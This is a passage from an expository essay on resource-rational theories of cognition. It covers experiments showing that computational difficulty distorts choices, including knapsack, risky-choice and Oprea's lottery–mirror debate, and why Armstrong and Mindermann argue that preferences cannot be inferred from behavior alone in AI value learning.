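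Lieder and Griffiths reply that people never solve the formula themselves. They propose that evolution, childhood development and learning have already found a good procedure for most decisions, and the person only has to use it.

Rich and colleagues state this division of labor as formal problems. In Resource-Rational Action, a person uses a given heuristic and a mental picture of the situation to choose from a set of possible actions. Resource-Rational Heuristic is the problem of finding, among all possible heuristics, the one that best balances the value of the chosen action against the resources used to choose it. The mental picture has to come from a similar trade-off, which they call Resource-Rational Belief. Resource-Rational Action is easy by design, because evolution has to solve the other problems.

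To find out how hard evolution's task is, they define a general problem called Architecture Adaptation. An architecture, C, is a complete way of turning perceptions into actions. The problem starts from a set S of situations that matter to an organism, a function p that gives the organism's perception of each situation, and a score m between 0 and 1 for how good an action is in a situation. The task is to find an architecture of a given type for which

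(1/|S|) · Σ m(C(p(s)), s) ≥ v and cost(C) ≤ d

The average score over all the situations must be at least v, and the architecture's resource use must be no more than d. The highest possible v requires the best actions, while a lower v allows actions that are only good enough.

Rich and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard for resource-rational architectures, using a puzzle called Exact Cover by 3-Sets. Suppose nine friends need to share three taxis, and they have a list of trios who are willing to ride together. The puzzle is whether they can pick three trios from the list that include everyone exactly once. This is easy with nine friends, but the general problem, which allows groups of any size, is NP-hard. Rich and colleagues show how to translate every such puzzle, in polynomial time, into a case of Architecture Adaptation whose solution also solves the puzzle. A fast method for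 finding good architectures would therefore also solve the taxi puzzle quickly.

Perfectly rational architectures, by contrast, are tractable to evolve. Evolution would only have to produce one short program that lists every action, calculates each one's expected value and chooses the best, because the same program works in any environment. But the organism would need centuries to run it.

### The toolbox has the same problem

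Gigerenzer's theory of the adaptive toolbox, a collection of heuristics, might seem to avoid the tractability problem because it rejects optimization altogether. In this theory, the heuristics ignore most of the available information and people have a simple way to choose among them, so nobody has to calculate a trade-off.

But some process has to select the tools in the toolbox and match them to situations. Rich and colleagues model a toolbox as an architecture that uses only a few of the facts in a perception and responds quickly. They prove that adapting such a toolbox to its environment is also NP-hard. They find the same for the theory that the mind consists entirely of specialized modules.

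Lowering the standard doesn't help either. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (2021) shows that a process guaranteed to produce even minimally rational toolboxes would need astronomical computing resources. It also finds that the problem stays intractable under several plausible extra assumptions.

Rich and colleagues accept that evolution isn't an algorithm with a goal, and treat it as random mutation followed by selection. They argue that random search is still subject to the same limits as other computation, and that adding cultural evolution doesn't remove those limits.

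These results concern a process that would work for every possible environment, but human evolution had to work only in the environments our ancestors lived in, which may have been unusually easy to adapt to. Rich and colleagues note that the world may be "friendly" to both thinking and evolution. They would bet that evolution did part of the work and left people able to put together their own strategies as they go. People may therefore still have good heuristics, but the theorems show that an appeal to evolution is incomplete until someone explains which features of our environment made those heuristics possible to find.

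### Approximately good strategies

Lieder and Griffiths give a second version of the formula, which doesn't assume that people have the perfect procedure for each situation. Instead, a procedure has to do well on average across all the environments that fit what a person has learned or inherited. Because evolution and learning have limits too, Lieder and Griffiths expect people to fall short of even this standard, and to need heuristics for choosing heuristics. In planning studies they cite, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time spent, although they matched the best strategy only about 55% of the time.

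They also list conditions under which the assumption is likely to fail. People may not be resource-rational while they are still adjusting to a new environment, or in rare, low-stakes situations. If many procedures work almost equally well, evolution and learning favor the best one only weakly. An observer should therefore trust the theory more for a commuter's choice of daily route than for the choices someone makes in their first week in a foreign city.

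In a commentary published with the article, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that everyday behavior contradicts the theory. People drive drunk, hundreds have died taking selfies, and parachutists have forgotten to pull their ripcords. Davis and Marcus held that a serious version of the theory must claim that people balance effort against results optimally, and that people plainly don't.

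Lieder and Griffiths answered that always striking the perfect balance between thinking too little and too much would be even more intractable than making optimal decisions. A resource-rational person will sometimes be too impulsive and sometimes overthink, so a few bad decisions don't refute the theory. The theory concerns how well a way of thinking performs on average across the situations it is adapted to. This is a fair answer to a list of anecdotes, but it makes the theory harder to test because someone has to specify those situations. Davis and Marcus ask why we can recognize hundreds of old schoolmates yet forget a ten-digit passport number. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that human memory may be better suited to the environments in which it evolved than to those of the twenty-first century. That may be true, but the choice of environment gives theorists another assumption they can adjust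 to fit the evidence.

They reply more broadly that resource-rational analysis is a method for generating hypotheses about the mind. They agree that people are not perfectly resource-rational and may be far from it in some situations. The method is still useful if it leads researchers to good models faster than unguided guessing.

This is a reasonable position for psychologists, because they can compare each model with behavior and discard the ones that fail. But a value-learning system uses the model to interpret behavior, and it can't check its interpretation against what a person really wants, so it needs the assumption to be approximately true of the people it observes.

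### Choosing costs to fit the behavior

Several commentators worried that the theory could explain any behavior. Suppose our diner guesses at normal stakes, even though the rule of thumb scores 6 and guessing scores 4. A theorist can say that the rule's cost for this diner must be 5 instead of 2, which makes guessing optimal. The theorist can make any other method optimal in the same way, by giving each of its rivals an extra cost larger than that rival's advantage over it. Davis and Marcus wrote that in the limit the claim of optimality is meaningless, since "whatever the brain does is constrained by whatever the architecture is."

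Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs objected that if researchers can pick a new constraint for each topic, they can fit each set of data without explaining what the topics have in common. In the research that Lieder and Griffiths review, the scarce resource is time in studies of decisions, storage in studies of memory, the number of variables in studies of reasoning and effort in studies of language. Bates and colleagues proposed using one constraint for every topic, the amount of information that a mental system can carry. Richard Lewis and Andrew Howes, who had developed a similar method years earlier, warned that separate penalty terms could weaken the method by giving researchers more quantities to adjust. They called for a theory of what people find burdensome or rewarding, including mental effort.

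Lieder and Griffiths had already called the practice of revising assumed limits to fit data a "double-edged sword". They say researchers should ideally measure the limits independently, for example with tests of processing speed or working memory. If researchers have to estimate a cost from behavior, they should judge the model by how well it predicts behavior it was not built to explain. This requirement does restrict the theorist. If the rule of thumb costs our diner 5, and the other costs stay the same, the diner should switch from guessing to exact search once the stakes rise by more than a sixth. If the diner still guesses at ten times the normal stakes, the explanation is wrong.

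They reject the proposal of a single constraint because some limits are on how much computation a person can do with information, not on how much information a person can hold. They also concede that mental limits are hard to measure, which can make their models hard to refute in practice. Another commentator, Cvetomir Dimov, observes that many of the method's successes depend little on the details of people's mental capacities. In those cases, researchers have mostly avoided the measurements that would answer the objection.

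In a more recent defense, Fleig-Goldstein argues that researchers should assume people are optimal in order to find out exactly where they are not. Astronomers found Neptune in a similar way, because Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit. Each deviation points to some unknown limit, which researchers add to the model before looking for the next deviation.

His main example is how people learn categories, such as which insects sting. The ideal learner would consider every possible way of grouping the insects seen so far, which is intractable. A learner with limited memory could keep only a few groupings in mind and update those. Adam Sanborn and colleagues found that people's answers look most like those of a learner who keeps just one grouping, chosen partly at random. Thomas Icard ran simulations in which a learner with ten groupings did better than a learner with one. If people are still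 optimal, the extra groupings must take more mental effort than they are worth. Icard calculated that keeping a second grouping improves results by only 1 to 2% of the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong prediction, so even a little extra effort would explain why people don't keep one.

The calculation turns a vague appeal to mental effort into a minimum cost that researchers can look for. But it assumes that people are optimal, so it can't also be evidence that they are. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that the cost would be ad hoc unless it helped predict more than the behavior that suggested it, and he leaves that test to future research.

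## Evidence that computational difficulty changes people's choices

If computational limits shape behavior, people with the same goal should choose differently when a problem gets harder. An observer who overlooks the difficulty could mistake this for a difference in preferences. Researchers can look for this effect in experiments that pay people for good answers, because they then know in advance what participants are trying to achieve.

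### Packing a knapsack

In the knapsack problem, each item has a value and a weight, and the task is to find the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The problem is NP-hard, and people face versions of it when they budget money or plan a day. Suppose a hiker can carry 10 kilograms and is choosing among a tent (worth 12, weighing 6), a stove (worth 9, weighing 5) and a bag of food (worth 8, weighing 5). A hiker who uses the "greedy" method packs items in order of value per kilogram, so they take the tent first and can't fit anything else. Their pack is worth 12, but the stove and the food together would fit and are worth 17.

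The hiker can improve on this by trying each item as the first one in the bag and filling the rest greedily. Starting with the stove leads to the best answer. Computer scientists measure how hard a particular knapsack is by k, the number of items someone has to put in first for the greedy method to find the best answer. For this hiker k is 1, but it would be 0 if the greedy method had worked on its own.

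In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave 20 people eight knapsack problems. Each person tried every problem twice, with up to four minutes per attempt, and earned up to $4 per attempt depending on the value they packed. Participants found the best set of items in 37.4% of attempts. Success ranged from about 3% on the hardest problem to 74% on the easiest, and it fell as the number of items and k rose. In an earlier study of 124 people with the same problems, success also fell as k rose.

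People rarely found the best set, but they came close. The average attempt reached 97.4% of the highest possible value, while filling the knapsack at random would have reached 85.3%. Participants tried only about 14 different sets per attempt, out of an average of 1,381 possible full knapsacks. They tended to begin greedily and then swap items in and out.

Participants also rarely removed a wrong item that they had added early, so the first full knapsack strongly influenced the last one. An observer who assumed that people pack what they value most would conclude that participants were especially fond of these early items. Among participants who found the best set on their first attempt, 31.2% failed to find it on their second, although the values of the items had not changed. The same observer would conclude that these participants' tastes had changed.

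The results on effort are harder to interpret. After a short time, further searching brought no improvement on average, yet participants continued well beyond that point. Murawski and Bossaerts see this as violating the economic principle that people work only as long as the gain from more effort outweighs the effort itself. But participants couldn't tell whether a better set existed, so continuing may have seemed worthwhile. Participants also came closer to the highest possible value on the problems they solved least often. With only eight problems, this could reflect how those particular problems were built.

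### Predicting errors without knowing the method

The number k is specific to one problem and one way of solving it. Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, looked for measures that would work for any method and several kinds of problem. They used yes-or-no questions of three types:

| Task | Question | Size | Time limit | Average accuracy |
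|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Is there a route through all the cities no longer than this? | 20 cities | 40 seconds | 85% |
| Logic | Can these switches turn on every light? | 5 variables | 110 seconds | 87% |
| Knapsack | Is there a set worth at least this much within the weight limit? | 6 items | 25 seconds | 83% |

Each participant did one task, with 64 or 72 questions. The knapsack results came from an earlier experiment.

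The first measure depends on how demanding the question is. If the length limit for a route is generous, almost any sensible route will do, and if it is very tight, there is clearly none. Computers take longest on questions between these extremes, where a randomly generated question is about equally likely to have the answer "yes" or "no". Franco and colleagues found that people also made more errors on these questions in all three tasks. They spent longer on them too, by an estimated 5 seconds in the route task and 16 seconds in the logic task. (Participants couldn't choose how long to spend on the knapsack questions.)

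A second measure applies to individual questions. It is the distance between the target in the question and the best result anyone could achieve. For knapsacks,

distance = |target value − highest possible value| / total value of all items

Suppose the items are worth 100 altogether and the best set within the weight limit is worth 60. The question of whether someone can pack at least 30 has a distance of 0.30 and is easy. If the target is 58 or 62 instead, the distance is 0.02 and the question is hard. This distance accounted for 74% of the variation in accuracy between route questions and 47% between knapsack questions, but only 17% between logic questions. Every logic question with the answer "yes" had a distance of zero, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of the distance from the effect of the answer.

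An observer could use such measures to decide how much to trust a choice as evidence of what someone wants. The observer wouldn't need to know the person's method or, for the first measure, to solve the problem. But the measures predict only how often people make mistakes, and inferring preferences also requires knowing the direction of those mistakes. Franco and colleagues generated their questions at random, and they leave open whether the first measure works for the mix of problems that people meet in everyday life.

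### Paying for information

Resource-rational analysis predicts which shortcuts people will take, and therefore the direction of their errors. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (Krueger, Callaway and colleagues, 2022) tested these predictions on 2,368 people. Participants chose among six gambles, each with four possible outcomes. They could see how likely each outcome was but had to click to reveal any of the 24 payoffs, and in most conditions they paid a fee for each click. Each click stood for a step of thinking. Because the researchers set the fee, the experiment partly answers the objection that theorists can fit any behavior by adjusting how much effort they assume thinking takes.

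The researchers treated choosing what to look at next as a problem in its own right, and used reinforcement learning to find a nearly optimal clicking strategy for each of 50 conditions. The conditions differed in the size of the payoffs, the fee per click and how much more likely some outcomes were than others. Psychologists already knew two of the resulting strategies. In one, a person looks at almost everything, which is best when clicks are free. In the other, called Take-The-Best, a person compares all the gambles on the most likely outcome and ignores the other outcomes. Psychologists had overlooked two more strategies. In the simpler one, a person checks the most likely outcome of one gamble after another and stops at the first payoff that is good enough. In the other, they go on to check the second most likely outcome for the most promising gambles.

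People used all four strategies and mostly switched between them as the theory predicted. When the stakes rose, they looked at more payoffs. When clicks cost more, they looked at fewer and relied more on the simplest strategy. When one outcome was much more likely than the others, they concentrated on it.

Yet they earned only 57.1% as many points as the resource-rational program, a much larger shortfall than in the planning studies that Lieder and Griffiths cite. Krueger and colleagues divided the shortfall among four causes:

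| Cause | Share of the shortfall |
|---|---|
| Choosing a worse strategy than the program would | 63.0% |
| Possible hidden costs of clicking and reading | 23.0% |
| Carrying out the right strategy badly | 7.2% |
| Not picking the best gamble given what they had seen | 6.8% |

More than half of the largest share came from people picking a gamble without looking at anything when they should have looked. They often did this when the outcomes were about equally likely, which is when the program usually checked several payoffs.

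On average, participants made 3.8 fewer clicks than the program. The estimate for hidden costs assumes that each click had some drawback besides the fee, such as the effort of moving the mouse, and that people responded to it optimally. Krueger and colleagues point out that people may instead have looked at less than they should have. Only the fee was known, so an observer using the theory could still confuse avoiding effort with making a mistake.

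An observer who assumed that people trade off effort and reward perfectly would draw opposite conclusions from the two kinds of experiment. The observer would infer that the knapsack participants barely minded effort, since they continued when it brought them nothing, and that the people who gambled without looking either strongly disliked effort or did not care about money.

### A lottery and its riskless twin

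Both experiments had correct answers, or at least a known standard of success. Attitudes to risk are different, because economists usually treat them as tastes. Someone who prefers $18 to a 90% chance of $25 may simply dislike uncertainty, even though the gamble pays $22.50 on average.

*Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tested whether such choices depend on risk at all. Participants saw a description of 100 boxes, 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, a computer would open one box at random and pay out its contents, giving a 90% chance of $25. In the riskless version, which Oprea calls a mirror, the computer would open all the boxes and pay out the total divided by 100, which is 90 × $25 / 100 = $22.50 for certain. A participant who values the lottery at $18 could be avoiding risk, but giving the mirror the same value is a mistake,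 because it is worth $4.50 more.

Oprea measured these values by asking participants to choose between the boxes and a series of fixed sums that rose in steps of $1. The sum at which a participant switched from the boxes to the money showed what the boxes were worth to them. In the main experiment, 184 people valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors, in random order. Some boxes contained losses, which came out of money participants had received beforehand.

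With lotteries, the experiment reproduced a well-known result called the fourfold pattern. People seem to like risk when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and to avoid it when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, published in 1979, accounts for this by assuming that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. The same pattern appeared with mirrors, which involve no probabilities:

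| Boxes (the rest are empty) | What the mirror pays | Participants' average valuation | How the same valuation looks in a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 with +$25 | $2.50 | Too high | Liking risk |
| 90 with +$25 | $22.50 | Too low | Avoiding risk |
| 10 with −$25 | −$2.50 | Too low | Avoiding risk |
| 90 with −$25 | −$22.50 | Too high | Liking risk |

The pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, was about 80% as strong in mirrors. For example, a person might turn down a mirror with −$10 in 50 boxes and +$14 in the other 50, although it pays $2 for certain.

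People who deviated more from the average payoff in lotteries also did so in mirrors, with a correlation of 0.68. Only 14% of participants showed the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors. Three quarters said they used the same or mostly similar strategies for both.

Oprea concludes that much of what researchers measure as a taste for or against risk is a systematic mistake, caused by the difficulty of combining many amounts into one value. Showing 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference, so the arithmetic itself doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Oprea takes this to mean that people avoid the effort of setting up the problem. When 113 students did the experiment for five times the money, the fourfold pattern became weaker in both versions, and it was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. For loss aversion, the figure was only 54%.

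### Difficulty or confusion

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, re-analyzed the data and concluded that the experiment had confused people. The instructions included multiple-choice questions about how lotteries and mirrors work, and 75% of participants answered at least one incorrectly. Among the other 25%, the median participant valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

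Simonsohn gives further evidence on the research blog Data Colada. In the experiment, 21% of participants valued 10 full boxes more than 90, compared with about 3% who made this kind of error in earlier studies. Even among participants who had answered every question correctly, 12.4% did so. Sohn (2025), in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, reports a separate test of the mirror method, in which 55% of people valued 90 boxes of $25 less than 10 such boxes.

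Random answers can produce the fourfold pattern by themselves. Suppose the fixed sums run from $0 to $25, and one participant in five switches at a random point. These participants' valuations average about $12.50. If everyone else values the mirrors correctly, the group's average is

0.8 × $2.50 + 0.2 × $12.50 = $4.50 for 10 full boxes, and

0.8 × $22.50 + 0.2 × $12.50 = $20.50 for 90 full boxes.

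The group seems to overvalue the first mirror and undervalue the second, although no one in it does so systematically. The median valuations are still correct, at $2.50 and $22.50.

This is why the two sides disagree about which average to use. In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) shows that the mean valuations of error-free participants still follow the pattern in both mirrors and lotteries. Oprea argues that the median is misleading because it falls just inside the group who valued mirrors correctly. Among participants with only one or two errors, the median shows the pattern in both versions. The questions were also meant as training, and people made fewer errors as they went, so a single early error doesn't show that someone was still confused later.

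Oprea adds that about 75% of all deviations go in the direction of prospect theory. But random answers would mostly go in that direction too. A random point between $0 and $25 has a 90% chance of being above $2.50, and a 75% chance of being above $6.25, which is what a mirror with 25 full boxes pays. So we can't tell from the asymmetry whether people shared a rule of thumb or weren't paying attention.

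The correlation between lotteries and mirrors is better evidence, and Oprea finds it similarly strong among people who made no errors. The critics revised their comment in July 2025 to address it. In the new abstract, which Wu (2025) posted in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, they also attribute the correlation to noise, since someone who answers carelessly will look irrational in both versions. This could apply even to the people who made no errors, as some of them also valued 10 full boxes more than 90.

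A simpler experiment could avoid the problem by asking people to choose, for example, between $2.50 for certain and a 10% chance of $25, because random answers would only push the result towards an even split. In an experiment by Wu that Data Colada describes, people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones when the options were lotteries, but not when they were mirrors. In an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider that Oprea cites, however, people made nearly identical simple choices with mirrors and lotteries.

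Some people find it too tiresome to work out what a set of boxes is worth, so they give a rough answer near the middle. Oprea treats such answers as a response to complexity and Simonsohn treats them as measurement error, but both would advise an observer not to read them as preferences. They disagree about how common such answers are outside this experiment. If Simonsohn is right that the boxes were unusually confusing, most earlier measurements of risk attitudes still describe something people want, or at least how they respond to risk.

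### Whether the pattern was ever a preference

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that riskless choices can show the same pattern but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky derived the theory partly from general facts about perception, such as that people are more sensitive to changes in brightness or temperature than to absolute levels. They expected similar effects in riskless choices, and wrote in 1979 that the departures they described must lead to unacceptable consequences. Wakker thinks complexity helps explain why people weight probabilities and losses as they do, and so doesn't replace the theory.

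Part of the disagreement comes from the word "preference". Oprea uses it to mean the ranking that reflects what is good for the person, while economists commonly use it to mean whatever a person's choices reveal, including mistakes. In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea denies having rejected prospect theory and says researchers have long been unsure what exactly the theory describes.

The two economists largely agree about what this means for value learning. Neither thinks that an AI system should treat the fourfold pattern as something people want it to respect. Wakker even thinks prospect theory can help remove the pattern. In 2001 he, Han Bleichrodt and José Luis Pinto showed how to correct people's choices for probability weighting and loss aversion, to get closer to their "true tastes". An AI system could do the same, but it would need to know how much of a person's behavior to correct.

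### Apparent impatience

People may make the same kind of error in choices about time. Wakker notes that researchers have long known of similar effects in how people value delayed payments, and cites work by Jane Ebert and Drazen Prelec on people's insensitivity to the length of a delay.

A calculation shows how this could mislead an observer. Suppose someone discounts the future at a steady 4% a year, so that $100 in a year is worth $96.15 to them today. Working out such values is tedious, so their answers drift a fifth of the way towards $50, the middle of the scale. An observer who takes the answers literally would calculate these discount rates:

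| Delay | True value today | Stated value | Apparent discount rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $96.15 | $86.92 | 15.0% |
| 10 years | $67.56 | $64.04 | 4.6% |
| 30 years | $30.83 | $34.67 | 3.6% |

The person would seem very impatient about the coming year and patient about the distant future. Economists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting and often interpret it as a lack of self-control. A system that interpreted it the same way might start protecting the person from temptations they don't have. Real impatience would produce similar answers, so we can't tell from the answers alone which explanation is right.

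When a choice involves risk, an observer could try to separate the effect of difficulty from dislike of risk by asking for a riskless comparison. Suppose a participant values the lottery with 90 full boxes at $18 and its riskless mirror at $20, when the average payoff is $22.50. If the same mistake affects both valuations, difficulty accounts for $2.50 of the lottery's $4.50 shortfall and dislike of risk for the other $2. Oprea warns against assuming that mistakes are equally large in both versions, so this split is a rough estimate. The same method would attribute 97% of the fourfold pattern to difficulty in Oprea's main sample, but almost none of it for the median participant among those who made no comprehension errors. A system that only observes someone buying insurance has the equivalent of the $18 valuation, without the riskless valuation needed for the comparison.

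## Whether computational limits can single out what a person wants

An observer who watched someone for long enough, in enough situations, could learn to predict everything they do. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows a person's whole policy and exactly how the world responds to each action, and only has to work out the reward function. They prove that without assumptions about the planner, this observer can't rule out any reward function. The argument from computational limits therefore needs its third premise, that limits on thinking narrow down which preferences fit a person's behavior.

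### Four explanations of one habit

Suppose Maya eats either fruit or chocolate every afternoon, and her whole policy fits in a table with three rows. The last four columns are rival explanations of it. Each gives the reward for eating fruit, then the reward for eating chocolate:

| Situation | What Maya eats | Tempted | Indifferent | Greedy | Contrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She orders her snack in the morning | Fruit | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | −1, 0 |
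| The chocolate is in a cupboard | Fruit | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| The chocolate is on her desk | Chocolate | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, −1 |

Most people would choose the "tempted" explanation, in which Maya always wants fruit but gives in to chocolate she can see. Armstrong and Mindermann call the other three degenerate:

- **Indifferent:** Maya wants nothing. Her planner produces this behavior whatever the reward function is.
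- **Greedy:** Maya's planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Her reward function gives 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to anything else.
- **Contrary:** Maya dislikes everything she does. Her planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

All four explanations satisfy p(R) = π, but they call for different help. A system acting on the tempted explanation would hide the chocolate, and one acting on the greedy explanation would leave it on the desk. A system acting on the contrary explanation would swap every snack Maya chose for the other one.

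The indifferent planner also proves the general theorem that any reward function fits any behavior under some planner. A planner that ignores its reward function and does what Maya does will predict her behavior perfectly, whatever reward function it is paired with.

More data can't help, because the table is already complete. IRL researchers already knew of milder problems. Rawat and Rust point out that in both economics and IRL, several reward functions can explain the same behavior, even if people are rational. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward leaves a person's ranking of outcomes unchanged. An observer can remove much of the rest by watching a rational person in enough different environments. When the planner is unknown, the ambiguity is not harmless, and watching more environments doesn't remove it. Asking Maya what she wants doesn't help either, because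 her answer is also behavior, and each explanation can be extended to cover it.

A system that has to act on this information can't guarantee a small loss. Suppose it must choose Maya's snack, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. If it gives her fruit, the loss could be 2 points, because fruit might be worth −1 to her and chocolate 1. If it tosses a coin, the loss is at most 1 point on average. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues showing that no policy can guarantee a loss smaller than half of the worst possible one.

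### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a full description of something.

Suppose the shortest program for the sensible explanation of a real person's behavior is a million characters long. It contains a planner and a reward function. We can turn it into the indifferent explanation by adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward function, use the resulting behavior as the new planner, and set all rewards to zero. If the instruction takes 100 characters, the indifferent explanation needs at most 1,000,100 characters. The same instruction works on every explanation, including the simplest one, so the indifferent explanation is never more than 100 characters longer than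 the simplest. Similar instructions produce the greedy and contrary explanations.

This is true even if Maya's real wants and weaknesses give the most compact description of her behavior. The indifferent explanation can contain the same code, with the part we would call her wants labeled as part of her planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann suspect that the sensible explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones. They describe an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation has to specify how much of each price comes from this bias and how much from a real wish for the product. People also disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. The sensible explanation is longer because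 it has to settle many questions that the behavior leaves open. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture, supported partly by the fact that nobody has yet found a simple rule for inferring wants from behavior.

They do prove that every reward function has a rival that is its exact opposite. For any planner p, we can define a planner −p that reverses the rewards before acting on them, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

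−p(−R) = p(R) = π

In Maya's case, the rival explanation is that she would rather not eat fruit, but her thinking reverses her wants, so she chooses fruit unless she can see chocolate. The program for this explanation differs from the program for the sensible one by two minus signs.

Two explanations that are about equally simple can still differ greatly in probability. In the standard formal version of this preference for simplicity, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's initial probability, so if the minus signs take ten bits, the opposite explanation starts out about a thousandth as probable. But program length depends on the programming language, and in another language the sensible explanation might be the one with ten extra bits. The choice of language could therefore change the conclusion about whether Maya likes fruit, even though it has no bearing on what she likes.

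### Adding running time

Some short programs take centuries to run, and no brain could use them. If simplicity favors the wrong explanations, perhaps a measure that also counts running time would exclude them. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea in an appendix, with two measures:

Kt(p, R) = min [ l(αₚ) + l(α_R) + log t(αₚ(α_R)) ]

KT(p, R) = min [ l(αₚ) + l(α_R) + t(αₚ(α_R)) ]

Here αₚ is a program for the planner, α_R is a program for the reward function, and l is the length of a program. The last term depends on t, the time it takes to run the planner on the reward function. "Min" means we use the programs with the lowest total. With logarithms to base 2, doubling the running time adds as much to Kt as one extra bit of program. KT is stricter because it counts every step.

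The indifferent explanation does well on both measures. Its planner doesn't use the reward function, so it needs only the time required to produce the behavior. No explanation can be faster, because every explanation has to produce the behavior.

The greedy explanation need not be much slower. To choose among 40 pension funds, a greedy planner would normally check the reward for each one. The reward is 1 for whichever fund the person would choose, so the planner would work out the person's choice 40 times. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this repetition by letting the planner read the program for the reward function. If that program has the form "1 for whatever this person does", the planner works out the choice once and copies it. The same shortcut works for the contrary explanation. Without it, the repetition would add only about five bits to Kt.

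Other repairs fail too. Limiting only the reward function's complexity doesn't exclude the indifferent explanation, in which every reward is zero. Limiting only the planner's complexity doesn't exclude the greedy explanation, whose planner is about as simple as possible. Some people have suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex. This would exclude all three degenerate explanations, but not mixtures of them, such as one that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest.

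These results show that tractability alone does not identify preferences. A person's brain produces behavior in real time, so it must use some reasonably fast process, and the degenerate explanations can include that same process. Any time limit that excluded the indifferent explanation would also exclude the true one. Tractability can still rule out particular accounts of a person's behavior, such as that a chess player searched every line to the end and chose to lose. But it can't rule out any reward function, because each one can be paired with a fast planner that ignores it.

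### Assuming that people pursue what they want

Resource-rational analysis assumes more than a time limit. It also assumes that people balance results against effort, like the diner who could choose a meal by exact search, a rule of thumb or a guess. Suppose an observer sees this diner use the rule of thumb, and wonders whether they might want the opposite, so that the meals are worth −10, −8 and −4:

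| Procedure | Net value if the diner wants good meals | Net value if the diner wants bad meals |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search | 10 − 7 = 3 | −10 − 7 = −17 |
| Rule of thumb | 8 − 2 = 6 | −8 − 2 = −10 |
| Guess | 4 − 0 = 4 | −4 − 0 = −4 |

A resource-rational diner who wanted bad meals would guess. The observed diner used the rule of thumb, so the theory excludes the opposite reward function. But a contrary diner, who wanted bad meals and always worked toward good ones, would also use the rule of thumb, with exactly the same effort. The assumption that people pursue their rewards excludes the contrary diner, and the effort of thinking plays no part.

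The assumption also excludes the indifferent explanation, since a diner who wanted nothing would make no effort. But it allows a version of the greedy explanation in which the diner wants to order exactly as they did. To rule that out, the observer has to restrict what people can want, for example by assuming that the diner cares about the meal and not about how they choose it.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. These assumptions concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior, and no amount of observation can establish them. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

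They doubt that resource rationality can provide the right assumptions. They write that it could in theory show that many biases are the best use of limited computation in some ancestral environment, but that doing this in practice seems extremely difficult. It would also assume that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which "is certainly not the case". For example, someone who wants no children may still have mental shortcuts that evolved to help their ancestors raise many. This objection is strong against versions of the theory that rely on evolution, but weaker for shortcuts that people learn during their own lives, because people can learn these from results that matter to them.

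Evolution also cannot show that people pursue their wants. Natural selection acts on behavior, and a creature that wants the opposite of what an ordinary creature wants, but works against its own wants, behaves just like the ordinary one. It would therefore be just as likely to survive.

A better defense is that wanting something partly means tending to pursue it, so if a person works against a reward function in every situation, it doesn't describe their wants. This rules out the contrary explanation, but it doesn't tell us how to judge Maya, who pursues fruit in two situations out of three.

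Armstrong and Mindermann also think some such assumptions are reasonable. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. The theorem also applies to human observers, so people who agree must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions, together with enough data, would let a system infer the rest.

Evidence about how someone thinks could also help where behavior can't. In another of their examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by losing. In this hand the two goals are opposites. If Alice wants money, she estimates her chances from the cards and calls because she expects to win. If she wants to lose, she estimates her chances from Bob's confident play and calls because she expects him to have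 an even better hand. An observer who could follow her reasoning would know which goal she had. But the observer would first have to know that a pattern in her brain represents her chance of winning, and working that out also takes interpretation.

### Disliking the search or liking the default

Even if we assume that people pursue what they want, we can easily mistake reluctance to think through the options for a preference among them. Suppose an employer puts an employee's pension savings into a default fund and offers 40 others. Ten years later the money is still in the default. The employee may like this fund, or may dislike comparing 40 funds.

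Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, traces this problem to the economists Henry Block and Jacob Marschak, who in 1960 distinguished the "desirability" of an option from its "perceptibility". If someone takes an orange without noticing that an apple is also available, the choice doesn't show that they prefer oranges. Ordinary choice data don't record what people noticed.

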